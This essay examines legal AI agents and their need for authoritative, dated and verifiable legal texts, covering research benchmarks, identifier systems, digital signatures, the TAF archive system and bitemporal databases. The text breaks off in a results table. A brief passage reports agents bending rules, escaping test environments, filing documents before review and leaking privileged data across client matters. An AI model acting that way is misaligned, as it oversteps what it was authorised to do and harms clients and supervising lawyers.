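# Autonomous AI agents in law and their need for verifiable access to legal sources

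## What legal agents do and why access to sources is said to hold them back

A legal agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a legal task in several steps, using tools such as search and document retrieval. Most run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learns patterns from vast amounts of text and uses them to write new text. Lawyers use legal agents to research questions of law, review contracts and draft documents, and some courts use them to sort filings. Many people who study or sell these systems think the main thing agents lack is access to the law itself. They argue that nobody should rely on a legal agent until it can retrieve authoritative, dated versions of the law and leave a record that others can check.

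A chatbot replies to a question and waits for the next one. Butler (2026), in *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings*, quotes Ankita Upadhyay of the publisher Thomson Reuters on how agents differ: "generative AI gives you an answer. Agentic AI takes an action." In Palm Beach County, Florida, an agent identifies each document an attorney files, extracts its data and routes it to the right place. It has handled up to 5 million documents. *LegalWebAgent* (2025) describes a system for the public that makes a plan from a user's query and then browses and operates websites. Older legal-aid tools offered fixed question-and-answer pages or scripted chatbots.

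*LLM Agents in Law*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), traces the difference between agents and chatbots to planning, memory and tools. Planning breaks a long task into smaller ones, memory carries findings from one step to the next, and tools let the model use outside resources, such as a database of court decisions. The boundary is not sharp, since a chatbot that can search the web already uses a tool.

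### One research task, from question to memo

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of research agents created by the company Vals AI, includes a sample question that shows what the work involves. A Virginia company that hauls refrigerated freight chooses two new trailers from a manufacturer. A Virginia finance company buys them for $85,000 each and leases them to the hauler for 60 months at $2,200 a month per trailer. Four months after delivery, both compressors fail. The manufacturer agrees to repair them under its warranty, then goes into liquidation. The lease contains no warranty from the finance company and makes the payments "absolute and unconditional." The hauler has stopped paying. May it stop, and is the finance company liable for the defective trailers?

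A lawyer would begin with jurisdiction, the territory and subjects over which a legislature or court has power. Each American state has its own laws and courts alongside the federal ones, and the facts here point to Virginia. The lawyer would then turn to the statutes, the laws passed by a legislature, and in particular to Virginia's version of Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on leasing goods that each state enacts separately, sometimes with changes. Under the uniform text, a business that accepts goods under a "finance lease" must generally keep paying the financier, and it gets the benefit of the supplier's warranties instead. One way for a lease to qualify is for the customer to receive a copy of the purchase contract before signing, which the hauler did, according to the question.

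The researcher also looks at case law, the decisions in which courts have applied such rules. An earlier decision that guides a later one is a precedent. A ruling by Virginia's highest court on Virginia law binds the state's lower courts, while a ruling from Ohio can only persuade them. Lawyers call the statutes and decisions that a court must follow controlling authority. The researcher has to find it, check that no later decision or amendment has displaced it, and write a memo applying it to the trailers.

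An agent can divide this work among several components. In *LawCompass* (2026), a planner breaks the question into subtasks. For each subtask, an executor chooses where to look (a statute database, a case repository, the web or the user's own documents) and summarizes what it finds, with citations. A synthesis component merges the summaries into a report. If the planner fails, the system follows a fixed template of compiling the legal authorities, retrieving the cases and analyzing the practical risks. It also has a simpler question-answering mode that returns a short reply.

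Drozdov and colleagues gave each model web search, a search tool for court opinions, a page reader, a way to query the documents it had collected, and a way to submit its answer. On the trailer question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 tool calls. It searched the web and case law to frame the issue, read the controlling provisions and decisions, extracted passages and submitted an answer. All eight authorities it cited checked out, but it missed one of the 12 required points. Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and covered every point but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never used the court opinion search. All three failed because the marking scheme gives no credit for partly correct answers.

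The basic technique for fetching sources is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the language model's input before it writes an answer. Simple RAG does this once, but an agent can do it repeatedly, using the results of each search to choose the next.

To search a live legal database, the agent also needs a connection to it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, connects AI systems to outside data and tools, so a database owner can build one connection for many AI products. In May 2026 the Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, used MCP to open CourtListener, its free collection of court decisions and filings, to Claude. *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener's Full Functionality* (O'Diah, 2026) announced the connection.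 *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise for Legal* (Whiston, 2026) reported the same link to Google's legal product in August. MCP carries requests and replies but does not make the data complete or current. At the May launch, the Free Law Project was still scanning older American case law and building a tool to show whether a case remains good law.

### The argument, premise by premise

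The case for putting access first runs as follows:

1. A legal answer is right only for a given place, court and date.
2. A language model's memory of the law stops when its training stops, and the model cannot show where any part of that memory came from.
3. An agent builds later steps on earlier ones, and people review fewer of those steps.
4. Courts and clients must be able to check the result.
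5. Therefore verifiable access to the law has to come before deployment.

Verifiable access here has three requirements. The agent needs an authoritative source, meaning a text that a court would accept as the law or that a reader can trace to such a text. It needs the point-in-time version, which is the wording in force on the relevant date. It also has to keep an audit record of what it asked, which source and version it received, and what it did with them.

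*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026), written at Brazil's Federal Senate, gives the fullest defense of the claim about place, court and date. Brazil's constitution did not protect a right to housing in 1999, because an amendment added that right in 2000. A system that searches by similarity has no principled way to tell which version was in force in 1999, since the two share most of their words. De Martim concedes that this picture suits theories that trace legal validity to formal acts better than realist theories, which look for the law in what judges do. The concession does little to weaken the claim, because a realist also needs to know which judges made a decision and when.

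Liu and colleagues point out that a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, stay fixed after training, so the model does not learn new law and its mistakes are hard to trace. They propose moving authority from the model to databases that people can inspect. There is good evidence that this helps, since the share of fully correct answers fell by 22.5 percentage points on average when Drozdov and colleagues took the tools away.

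But de Martim argues that retrieval has changed the errors legal systems make rather than removed them. Earlier systems invented cases, whereas systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date, incomplete or detached from the official act that gave them force. If so, access to legal sources is not enough unless it is also verifiable. The paper relies on legal theory and worked examples rather than a test comparing existing systems, so it does not establish how common these subtler errors are.

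To illustrate how errors accumulate, suppose that each of 38 steps is right 98 percent of the time, that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. The chance that every step is right is then 0.98 to the power of 38, or about 46 percent. Walker, in *Governing agentic AI in legal practice*, gives the example of a superseded clause in a firm's bank of standard documents, which can spread through dozens of client matters. The calculation does not fit real agents exactly, because a later step can also catch an earlier mistake. The five models that earned full marks on the trailer question each made between 37 and 45 tool calls, more than some of the models that failed. The claim that people review less is plausible, but it is the least documented part of the argument. Butler relays a warning that agents can file documents or write to clients before anyone checks the work, but gives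 no figures on how often that happens.

Few lawyers would dispute that others must be able to check an agent's work, especially since courts began to penalize lawyers for citing cases that chatbots had invented. But what checking requires is less settled. A judge can confirm that a cited decision exists and supports the point with only an accurate citation and a library, but a firm needs the audit record to find out why its agent relied on that decision and overlooked another. Tony Randle of the law firm Shoosmiths takes the stricter view. In LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a mid-2026 survey report, he argues that a firm does not really govern its AI unless it can trace the AI's work step by step from the answer back to the source.

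The premises don't support so broad a conclusion, because plenty of legal work doesn't require looking up the law. The lawyer Zack Shapiro has described giving Claude a purchase agreement, its disclosure schedules and a letter of last-minute demands from the buyer's lawyers on the evening before a deal was due to close. Claude needed only these documents to find, within minutes, that two of the demands contradicted statements the buyer's side had already confirmed. Sorting filings in Palm Beach County is similar. A lawyer who checks every authority by hand can also use an agent with poor access to sources, but loses much of the time saved. The argument is strongest where an agent states what the law is and nobody repeats the research.

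### Who makes the argument, and what they gain

Researchers in legal informatics, the study of legal information and computing, treat access to sources as a matter of system design, as de Martim does, while open-law groups treat it as a matter of citizenship. O'Diah worries that people can now reach the law but cannot trust AI tools' answers about it. Kunnas, in *The Law in Force Should Be Knowable*, argues that anyone should be able to reproduce a statute's text on a given date from the acts that changed it, and that a language model working from an outdated text only amplifies the error. Kunnas says that interpretation requires a correct text but that the text cannot replace interpretation, a more modest claim than publishers tend to make.

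*Legal AI is splitting in two* (Wong, 2026) gives a publisher's view, that of the chief product officer of Thomson Reuters. It describes how a company's lawyer tested Claude on a contract and Claude drew on Wikipedia. Wong blames the surrounding system rather than the model, because nobody had connected the model to authoritative content. Thomson Reuters sells such content, which Wong says took decades and billions of dollars to build. Wolters Kluwer's *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) also puts content quality ahead of algorithms.

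These companies have a large financial stake in this claim. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported $788 million in third-quarter revenue from its legal segment, up 9 percent from a year earlier. Wong reports that its shares had fallen more than 30 percent in February as Anthropic moved into legal software. Bob Ambrogi, in LawNext's *Two legal research providers launch MCP integrations with Claude* (2026), remarks that the company's case "conveniently positions" its own products as the indispensable last stage of legal work. Open-law advocates also have some stake in the matter. The Free Law Project sells data licenses and higher levels of access, and Kunnas is promoting LawVM, a program that reconstructs statutes.

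The argument may still be right, but this is a reason to look closely at the publishers' evidence. In the LexisNexis survey of 543 UK legal professionals, 81 percent felt more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. The share worried about inaccurate output rose from 57 percent in early 2024 to 83 percent, even though most tools now link to their sources. LexisNexis infers that lawyers doubt the quality of those sources, but lawyers might equally doubt how the models use them. The test by Drozdov and colleagues is better evidence. Its agents worked with the open web and CourtListener, so it supports access to law in general rather than to any publisher's collection.

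### Other candidates for the main obstacle

An agent that could fetch the right text for any place and date and log every step might still fail at legal reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that agents often fail to adjust their conclusions when researchers remove or change key facts in a case, which suggests that they rely on surface patterns. De Martim expressly leaves aside disputed facts, judicial discretion and the application of vague standards. In the trailer case, an agent with a perfect copy of Virginia's code would still have to judge whether the hauler had "accepted" trailers that broke down after four months. Even with tools, the best model in the test by Drozdov and colleagues got only 42.9 percent of questions fully right. Poor reasoning does not explain the whole shortfall, because the agents had no citator, a service that shows how later decisions treated a case.

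Even an agent with excellent sources can do something that nobody authorized, so supervision is a separate problem. In Legal Futures' *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (2026), Tom Sorell, Josh Kelsall and Maria Liakata observe that developers of general models have not made obeying rules a priority in training, and they ask what recent escapes from test environments mean for legal practice. People may also stop watching. In Economist Enterprise's *The burden of proof*, an advertisement feature for LexisNexis, the company's technology chief, Greg Dickason, fears that lawyers will come to trust AI as drivers came to trust navigation apps. A supervisor can use an audit record to find out what went wrong, but not to take back a document that the agent has already filed.

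Better access to legal sources does not improve confidentiality and could weaken it, because a query to an outside database can reveal a client's concerns. The larger danger is inside the firm. According to Butler, Upadhyay warns that one wrong permission setting can let an agent read privileged material and carry it into other clients' matters, silently and repeatedly. In the LexisNexis survey, 53 percent of respondents named leaks of confidential data as a concern.

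Finally, liability depends on who made the decision. Professional conduct rules assume that a lawyer makes every material decision, and Upadhyay points out that a long chain of automated steps makes it hard to tell where the lawyer's judgment ended. Randle expects mistakes to lead to negligence claims, regulatory action and court sanctions, and holds that the firm, not the tool, remains accountable for the work. A good record would help a court reconstruct the error but would not settle how the firm, the software company and the supplier of the legal text should divide the loss.

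## How a legal text can be identified and shown to be authentic

An agent working on the refrigerated trailers might retrieve a web page that looks like Title 8.2A of the Code of Virginia, the state's law on leases. Before relying on it, a lawyer needs to know which document it is, whether Virginia treats that text as official, and whether anyone has altered it since publication. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A volunteer's website may label and copy a statute correctly but have no official standing, and an intruder may have altered the text on the state's own site.

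### Names that software can read

A ruling by one country's supreme court used to have a different number in every database that held it, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *European Case Law Identifier (ECLI)*. A person can work around this by searching for the parties' names, but software works better with an identifier that every database shares. European governments have agreed on one identifier system for legislation and another for court decisions.

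The European Legislation Identifier (ELI) turns the name of a law into a web address. The Council of the EU's *Council Conclusions on the European Legislation Identifier (ELI)* (2017) add a common vocabulary for facts about a law, such as its type and date, and a way to embed those facts in web pages so that software can read them. Countries may adopt any of these parts or none.

EUR-Lex's *EU Publications Office*, a guide to the addresses on the EU's legal website, includes an example that reads, after the web domain, `eli/dir/2000/31/art_1/par_2/oj`. It points to the EU's directive on electronic commerce, and each part has a meaning:

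| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `eli` | The identifier system |
| `dir` | The type of act, a directive |
| `2000` | The year |
| `31` | The number of the act within that year |
| `art_1/par_2` | Article 1, paragraph 2 |
| `oj` | The text as it appeared in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws |

The ending of the address matters most to an agent because it determines the version of the text. A date in place of `oj` returns a consolidation, which works later amendments into the original act. With neither ending, the address generally leads to the latest available text. The same address can therefore return different wording next year, and an agent that records only this short form has not recorded which version it read. The middle of the address points to a paragraph, but EUR-Lex still returns the whole directive, so the agent has to find the paragraph itself. Some older numbers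 are also ambiguous. For example, two decisions from 2009 share the number 912, and the plain address returns a list of both.

Each country also designs its own address pattern. Spain's address for one 2013 law is `eli/es/lo/2013/12/20/9`, which gives the country, the type of law, the full date and then the number. A program that expected the EU's pattern would read the month, 12, as the law's number.

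Court decisions can be identified by a European Case Law Identifier (ECLI). The e-Justice Portal gives the example `ECLI:NL:HR:2009:384425`, which would refer to decision 384425 of the Dutch Supreme Court from 2009, but notes that no such decision exists. A language model can just as easily generate a well-formed ECLI for a nonexistent case. The portal's lookup service returns a decision's details where it has them. A successful lookup is good evidence that a decision is real, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it is not, because coverage is incomplete. Only seventeen member states had put ECLI into public databases by 2019, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Conclusions on the European Case Law Identifier (ECLI)* (2019), and each state chooses which of its courts take part. The original and corrected versions of a decision also share the same ECLI, though the draft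 proposed an extension to distinguish them.

Akoma Ntoso, an international standard that grew out of a United Nations project for African parliaments, marks where each section of a law begins and ends, which an identifier alone does not do. It uses XML, a format that puts labels around pieces of text. Each section has its own ID and contains labels for its number, heading and content, so an agent can extract section 12 without having to work out the layout of a PDF. A header identifies the law, the version and the file separately, and can list the dates of amendments. On the UK's legislation.gov.uk, users can get a law in this format by adding `/data.akn` to its address. But anyone can write an Akoma Ntoso file, so the format is not evidence that the contents are official.

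### Official texts and informative ones

In a 2024 survey by the European Forum of Official Gazettes, all but one of the responding gazettes had an electronic version, and about half still had a printed one. Online texts do not always have legal force, and their status can differ between pages of the same website.

On July 1, 2013, the EU made the electronic edition of its Official Journal the authentic one, meaning the one with legal force. EUR-Lex's *Publication of the Official Journal* traces the change to a 2007 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that the EU could not enforce an act against individuals without properly publishing it in the Journal, and that putting the text online did not count as proper publication. An archived EUR-Lex page, *Official Journal*, lists three exceptions, issues from 2013, 2014 and 2019 for which the printed version is binding because of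 IT failures.

The Journal contains each act as the EU adopted it, and an amending act may contain little more than instructions to replace certain words with others. Most readers want the consolidated text, which EUR-Lex also publishes, but with a warning that consolidated texts "have no legal effect" and are for documentation only. The warning applies even to the consolidated version of the regulation that made the electronic Journal binding. An agent will tend to use the consolidated text because it is far easier to work with, which is reasonable for research, provided the agent checks any wording it quotes to a court against the original act and its amendments.

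*United Kingdom*, the EU Publications Office's profile of the country's official publishing, lists the online text on legislation.gov.uk as legally binding from 2002. But an Act of Parliament does not need to be published to take effect, since courts recognize it either way, so a typing error on the website would not change the law. The site carries both the original wording and a revised version with later amendments, both under the official printer's authority. According to the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), editors keep all Acts up to date, along with most regulations and other secondary legislation made since 2014. For some older secondary legislation, an agent may find only the original wording.

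Each U.S. state decides which version of its law is official, and for a long time that was usually the printed one. In 2011 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, proposed the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act (UELMA) to give online law the same standing. A state that enacts it must give users a way to confirm that official electronic material is unaltered, preserve that material, and keep it permanently available to the public. Courts in that state and in every other state with the act then presume that an authenticated copy is accurate, so a lawyer can use another state's online statute without first proving its accuracy.

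*Enhancing Legal Document Security and Accessibility with TAF* (Vaderna, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 states have enacted UELMA. *UELMA Enactments*, a list from the American Association of Law Libraries, shows that coverage varies by state. Colorado included agency rules with the effect of law, whereas Arizona covered only its constitution and statutes. Cost does not look like the main barrier. California estimated $135,000 to $165,000 for setup and $40,000 to $70,000 a year after that, and Arizona expected no fiscal impact.

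The German federal government's promulgation platform carries the official texts of laws as adopted, but many of these only amend other laws, which makes them hard for an agent to use. *Website's Content and Description*, the platform's English page, says that such acts are not always understandable on their own and refers readers to Gesetze im Internet, a free government site with nearly all current federal law in consolidated but unofficial form.

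No such site exists for past law. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, needed old versions of six German statutes to test language models. Germany has no public, legally authoritative database of historical consolidated statutes in machine-readable form, so they used buzer.de, a private website with unofficial consolidated versions and the dates each was in force. A developer of a German legal agent must also either trust a private editor or rebuild the old wording from decades of amending acts. The private site may well be accurate, but nobody can check it against an official consolidated text for the same date, because none exists in usable form.

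Even for the law now in force, Germany has no free, uniform and complete digital collection, according to *Open Data in der Justiz* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom. Since Gesetze im Internet covers federal law almost fully, the gaps are presumably in state and local law. A new federal portal, NeuRIS, is meant to replace three existing government sites. DigitalService, the public company developing it, began a pilot in 2025 and plans to finish in 2028. The portal's planned open interface would let other software fetch the data, making official texts easier for agents to obtain. But the portal would close the historical gap only if it also held dated past versions and the government vouched for their authenticity.

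Even an official text can contain errors. Wallace and Rehaag (2025), in *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data*, describe how in 1875 Canada's Parliament required the new Supreme Court to publish its own decisions. Lawyers complained that these official reports came late and were full of mistakes. The report of *Milloy v. Kerr* omits one judge's reasons because the judge had mislaid them and told the reporter to go ahead without them.

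### Detecting alterations

Hash functions largely solve the problem of showing that a file has not changed. A hash function computes a short value of fixed length from a file of any length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single "may" to "must" gives a completely different one. There are 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

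A hash on its own offers little protection, because an intruder who can replace a statute on a website can also replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature closes this hole with a pair of mathematically linked keys:

1. The publisher computes the hash of the text.
2. The publisher uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature from that hash.
3. The publisher releases the text and the signature together.
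4. The reader computes the hash of the copy that arrived.
5. The reader uses the publisher's public key, which anyone may have, to check that the signature matches this hash.

The check fails if someone has changed the text or signed it with a different key. The reader still has to know that the public key belongs to the publisher, so a trusted organization issues a certificate linking the two. The Official Journal carries a "qualified" signature or seal, a category with strict requirements under EU law, and EUR-Lex publishes the certificates. Readers can run the check with CheckLex, a free tool. According to the Publications Office of the EU's *Legal notice* for the tool, a successful result guarantees that nobody has altered the document since it went online. The check does not detect mistakes that an official made before signing.

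A signature also covers only one file. Since October 2023 the EU has published each act as a separate authentic PDF, but an agent often works from a web page or from a passage that a search tool has cut from a longer document. The signature on the PDF does not authenticate either of these. The agent would have to verify the PDF and then compare the text it is using with the text in the PDF.

### A system that signs the history of the law

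Signing each document separately does not reveal that one is missing. If an intruder deletes an amendment and restores the old statute with its genuine signature, every remaining signature is still valid. Software companies face the same threat, since an attacker can bring back a fixed security flaw by giving a computer an old, signed version of a program. The Archive Framework (TAF), from the American nonprofit Open Law Library, adapts software defenses against this attack to published law. Fourteen US jurisdictions use it, including Washington, D.C., Baltimore and several tribal governments. In December 2025 the University of Wisconsin Law School (2025) reported that Maryland had become the first state to publish its regulations with this kind of protection.

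TAF combines two existing tools, Git and The Update Framework (TUF). Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, gives each saved version of a collection a hash that depends on its contents and on the previous version's hash, so changing an old version alters every later hash. But whoever controls the server can rewrite the entire chain and present the result as the original. TUF protects software updates with signed records that an attacker cannot forge by taking over the server. However, it authenticates only the latest version and treats older ones as a possible attack, so it is unsuitable for lawyers, who often need older versions.

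TAF extends the signed records to every version. When a city amends its code, its staff prepare the new files as before and save them in Git. They then enter the new version's hash in a separate record, along with any dates the city chooses, such as the day the change takes effect, and sign that record with keys stored on hardware devices. The most sensitive keys work only in combination, for example three out of six, so a thief with one of them cannot authorize a change.

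The reader's software starts from a version that the reader has confirmed with the publisher by some other route. It then checks the signatures and numbering of each later version in order and compares the recorded hash with the actual files. At the first mismatch, it stops and keeps the last good version. Vaderna and colleagues found that checking the 3,346 signed versions in the records of San Mateo, California, took 20.8 seconds, and adding one more took less than 0.3 seconds. These times are short enough that an agent could run the check before every task.

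The software was also tested against seven attacks. It caught five outright, including attempts to alter the law without the keys and to change a signed date. It failed completely against an attacker who held enough keys to meet every signing requirement. In the remaining attack, which matters more for agents, someone deletes recent versions from both the law and the signed record. This can deceive a person downloading the collection for the first time, but anyone with an earlier copy gets an error. An agent that fetches a fresh copy for each task is always a first-time user, so it would need to remember the last version it verified or compare its copy with one that a library keeps.

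TAF encourages libraries and archives to hold such copies and log what they have verified. If those copies disagree, the software cannot determine which is right, and people would have to decide whom to believe. Vaderna and colleagues give the example of a government that forces every domestic publisher to rewrite the record, while a copy abroad preserves the true version.

The likelihood of such attacks is hard to judge. Vaderna and colleagues cite the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 and a 2021 ransomware attack on the Washington, D.C. police. These disrupted services or put sensitive data at risk, but none is known to have involved secretly rewriting a statute. So far, TAF's more visible benefits have been mundane. Several publishers reviewed decades of material before adopting it and found missing paragraphs and wrong numbering dating back to the 1970s. They also had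 to stop correcting errors silently, because TAF adds each correction as a new version and keeps the faulty one. If an agent relied on wording that was official for a single day, a lawyer can later confirm that the official text contained it.

The protection has a time limit because existing TAF collections rely on Git's older hash function, SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An insider could in principle prepare two such texts in advance, have colleagues sign one and later swap in the other. Forging a match for a statute already published is harder, and the 2017 result did not give outsiders a way to do it. Switching to SHA-256 would change the identifier of every past version, so the developers are holding off and aim for about ten years of protection.

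### Why a valid signature does not show that a law is in force

A valid signature shows that a legal text is exactly what the state published, but not that the text is still law. If a legislature repeals a section in March, the signature on January's text is still valid in April, because the check depends only on the text, the signature and the key. The section may cease to be law through a repeal, an expiry date or a court decision striking it down, but none of these changes the signed file. Proving that a law is in force therefore requires a complete and current record of later acts and decisions, to show that nothing has displaced it.

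With TAF, a reader can confirm that the publisher gave January 1 as a text's effective date and that nobody has changed it since. This makes it more reliable for a system to select a version by date. But the software accepts whatever date the publisher signs, so a wrong date entered by a clerk would also pass verification.

A text with a recent signature may still lack recent amendments. The National Archives aims to add amendments to the revised text on legislation.gov.uk within three months of their taking effect, and usually does so sooner. Until then, a message at the top of the page warns of outstanding changes. The list of changes behind that message typically takes four to eight weeks to update after new legislation arrives, so a page can report no known outstanding changes when an amendment is already in force. An agent that copies only the text of the section will also miss any warning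 that does appear.

Kunnas points out that a consolidated text does not always show how its editors derived it from the amending acts. If the editors made a mistake, a signature on the text would preserve it. The LawVM program could expose such a mistake because it treats every amending act as a set of instructions (replace this subsection, repeal that one from this date) and carries them out in order, producing a text to compare with the official consolidation.

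## How a system finds the version of the law that applied on a given date

A signature cannot show that a text is in force, so a system has to work that out from dates. Courts also get this wrong. In October 2019 a higher administrative court in Germany barred evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium, relying on outdated noise limits that a revised regulation had raised by five decibels two years earlier. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) gives the case as an example of what happens when lawyers lack reliable access to dated texts.

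### The dates a provision carries

Suppose that a legislature shortens the notice period for ending a lease. The change has at least five dates:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The legislature passes the amendment | March 1 |
| The official gazette publishes it | March 10 |
| The amendment enters into force | July 1 |
| An editor adds it to a legal database | July 20 |
| It begins to apply, to leases signed from this date | September 1 |

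A law can enter into force before it becomes applicable. For example, a lease signed in August falls under the old notice period if an amendment to that period is already in force but not yet applicable. The European Legislation Identifier therefore has separate fields for the two dates, as de Martim points out.

The database date shows which version of the law an agent could have found when it answered. On July 10, a client asks an agent which notice period will govern a lease the client plans to sign on September 1. An amendment will have changed the period by then, but the editor has not yet added it to the database, so the agent gives the old period. When the client complains in October, the database shows the new one. Unless the database also stored the date in July when the amendment was added, nobody can tell whether the agent misread the record or the record was out of date.

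Database designers call the period in which a rule has legal effect its valid time, and the period in which the database held a given entry its transaction time, or recording time. A database that stores both is bitemporal. To find a version, it needs the date of the legal question, D, and the date on which someone consulted the database, R. It looks for the entry that meets two conditions:

- effective from ≤ D < effective until
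- recorded from ≤ R < recorded until

With D set to September 1 and R set to July 10, the search returns the old notice period, which the agent saw. With R set to October, it returns the new one. De Martim finds that legal search systems rarely let users set the two dates separately. Many store a single date per provision and use it for both D and R, which works unless a law takes effect late or retroactively, or the gazette publishes a correction.

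Article 6 of Brazil's constitution gained the right to housing in 2000 and was amended again in 2010, 2015 and 2021. A database can store these versions in several ways. The simplest is to keep a full snapshot of the constitution after every amendment. This makes the 1999 text easy to find, but each snapshot repeats every unchanged article, and a similarity search may return many near-identical copies. Attaching a start and end date to each provision avoids the repetition, but does not by itself record which act changed it. An event-based database gives each amendment its own entry, linked to the provisions it altered, so an agent can trace the right to housing to Amendment 26 of 2000. De Martim favors combining event entries with bitemporal dates, but found few working systems in law that do so and have published tests.

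Even a complete history of the text can miss a change in the law. The words of Brazil's presumption of innocence have stayed the same since 1988, but the courts allowed convicted people to be imprisoned before their final appeal in 1991, stopped this in 2009, allowed it again in 2016 and stopped it in 2019. A database of the text alone would return the same wording for all of these dates, so an agent also needs dated court decisions and a way to tell which ones later courts have overruled. A new law can also contradict an old one without expressly repealing it. De Martim recommends that a system flag such conflicts for a lawyer unless a court or other authority has already settled them.

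### Rebuilding a text from its amendments

A database can store dated versions only if somebody has produced them by applying each amending act to the earlier text. In France, the government body that runs the Légifrance website does this by hand. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) explains that the resulting text has no legal value, yet the people who draft new laws start from it. An editor's mistake can therefore end up in the next amending act.

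Manual work also takes time. Prior, Hof and colleagues found that a change to Germany's law on data protection in telecommunications, effective May 14, 2024, was still missing from the government's consolidated text on July 30, 2025. An agent that relied on the official site would have missed the change for more than a year after it took effect.

Software can do some of this work when the source material is structured and consistent. According to the same study, a Japanese system from 2008 reached 99.47 percent accuracy with just sixteen text-matching patterns. A similar Greek system reached 37.1 percent, or 59.4 percent after manual corrections. Its developers had to work from inconsistent PDFs instead of the structured files available to the Japanese developers, and Greek legislators also vary their wording more.

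Language models cope better with varied wording, but they may also alter text that they should have copied. Later papers often quote two figures for how frequently they get the text exactly right, 50 percent for single amendments and 21 percent for chains of them. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, are one example. Both figures come from the 2025 study by Prior and colleagues. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the old text of a provision and the amending instructions, and asked for the new text. They then compared the result with the version on the government's site, ignoring only spaces and non-printing characters. The test covered 908 changes to four German codes:

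| Code | Exact after one amendment | Exact after a chain | Number of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | 75.93% | 28.67% | 28 |
| Civil Code | 59.32% | 55.56% | 9 |
| Commercial Code | 52.76% | 27.02% | 37 |
| Income Tax Act | 30.16% | 2.36% | 43 |
| All four | 50.33% | 20.51% | 117 |

Chains are harder because a later amendment may edit words that an earlier one inserted. If the model mishandled the insertion, the later amendment has no text to change. The average chain had 2.79 amendments. If each amendment had an independent 50.33 percent chance of being applied correctly, about 15 percent of chains of that length would be exactly right, so the observed 20.51 percent is roughly what accumulating errors would produce.

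Standard measures of text similarity can be high even when the text of the law is wrong. On single amendments, the Income Tax Act had the highest score for similarity of meaning, about 99 percent, but the lowest rate of exact matches. A legal expert reviewed 100 of the inexact texts. In 36, the error materially changed the section, for example by altering a threshold or an exception. In another 12, it was more serious, such as a "may" that became a "must." A local correction was enough to fix 78 of the 100 texts, provided someone noticed the error.

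These rates are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. GPT-4.1-mini was already a modest model in 2025, and some errors arose before consolidation, when the software extracted text from the gazette's multi-column PDFs. The researchers attribute the poor tax results in particular to these extraction errors. They also had to leave out five gazette issues with retroactive changes. The government's site does not correct its earlier versions, so there was no correct text to compare with, which a bitemporal archive would have provided.

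A safer design limits what the model writes. In the French project, software turns each amending act into a small program that makes the changes and leaves everything else untouched, similar to the LawVM approach described earlier. The translation can still be wrong, but an editor can check a short list of operations more easily than a rewritten tax code. With either design, statutes should be reconstructed when the database is prepared, because an agent that reconstructs one while answering a question adds a new chance of error every time.

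### The Munich test

In a 2026 study at the Technical University of Munich, Prior and colleagues then tested what happens when dated versions are available, putting 312 questions about German statutes to five models. An AI pipeline built on Gemini 3 Pro looked for provisions whose content had changed and wrote cases meant to come out differently under the old and new wording. Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed 697 candidate questions and rejected more than half, often because the change was only editorial or made no difference to the result.

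In 115 questions, the events follow an amendment that took effect after November 1, 2024, too late for the tested models to have learned it. Another 113 require an earlier version of one provision. In one of these, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful at the time, but the law changed in August 2017 to allow it. The remaining 84 questions involve several provisions, at least one of them in an earlier version.

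In one question about a tenancy, a landlord gives a tenant notice on February 10, 2025. The tenant cannot find another home and objects by email on February 20, citing hardship. The landlord rejects the objection because it is not a letter signed by hand. The models had to determine whether the objection is formally valid.

Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the Civil Code required the objection to be in "written form," which means a handwritten signature, so the landlord would have been right. Since January 1, 2025, "text form" has been enough. Section 126b defines this as a readable statement on a durable medium that names the person making it. An email qualifies, so the objection is valid. A model trained on the law as it stood in 2024, with no access to later sources, will probably classify the objection as invalid.

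Each model answered in four settings. In one it had no tools, and in another it could search the web. The other two used a collection of dated provisions and worked as follows:

1. A text-matching pattern finds the date of the facts in the question, here February 2025.
2. The system removes every version that was not in force on that date, including the old section 574b.
3. The language model names the statute that applies, the Civil Code.
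4. The system looks for relevant sections. In one setting, it compares the question with the remaining passages by similarity of meaning and keeps the six closest. In the other, the model picks sections from the statute's table of contents.
5. The system loads the full text of those sections.
6. The model writes its answer from that text.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 0 to 1 on whether they reached the right outcome, reasoned correctly, cited the right provisions and applied the right version. A legal expert independently scored 192 answers and mostly agreed with the model's scores, though less so on the choice of provisions. The table gives the percentages of answers with full marks for outcome, reasoning and version, in that order.

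| Questions and model | No tools | Web search | Dated texts, similarity search | Dated texts, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law: ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 / 0 / 14 | 47 / 3 / 17 | 83 / 50 / 75 | 83 / 46 / 73 |
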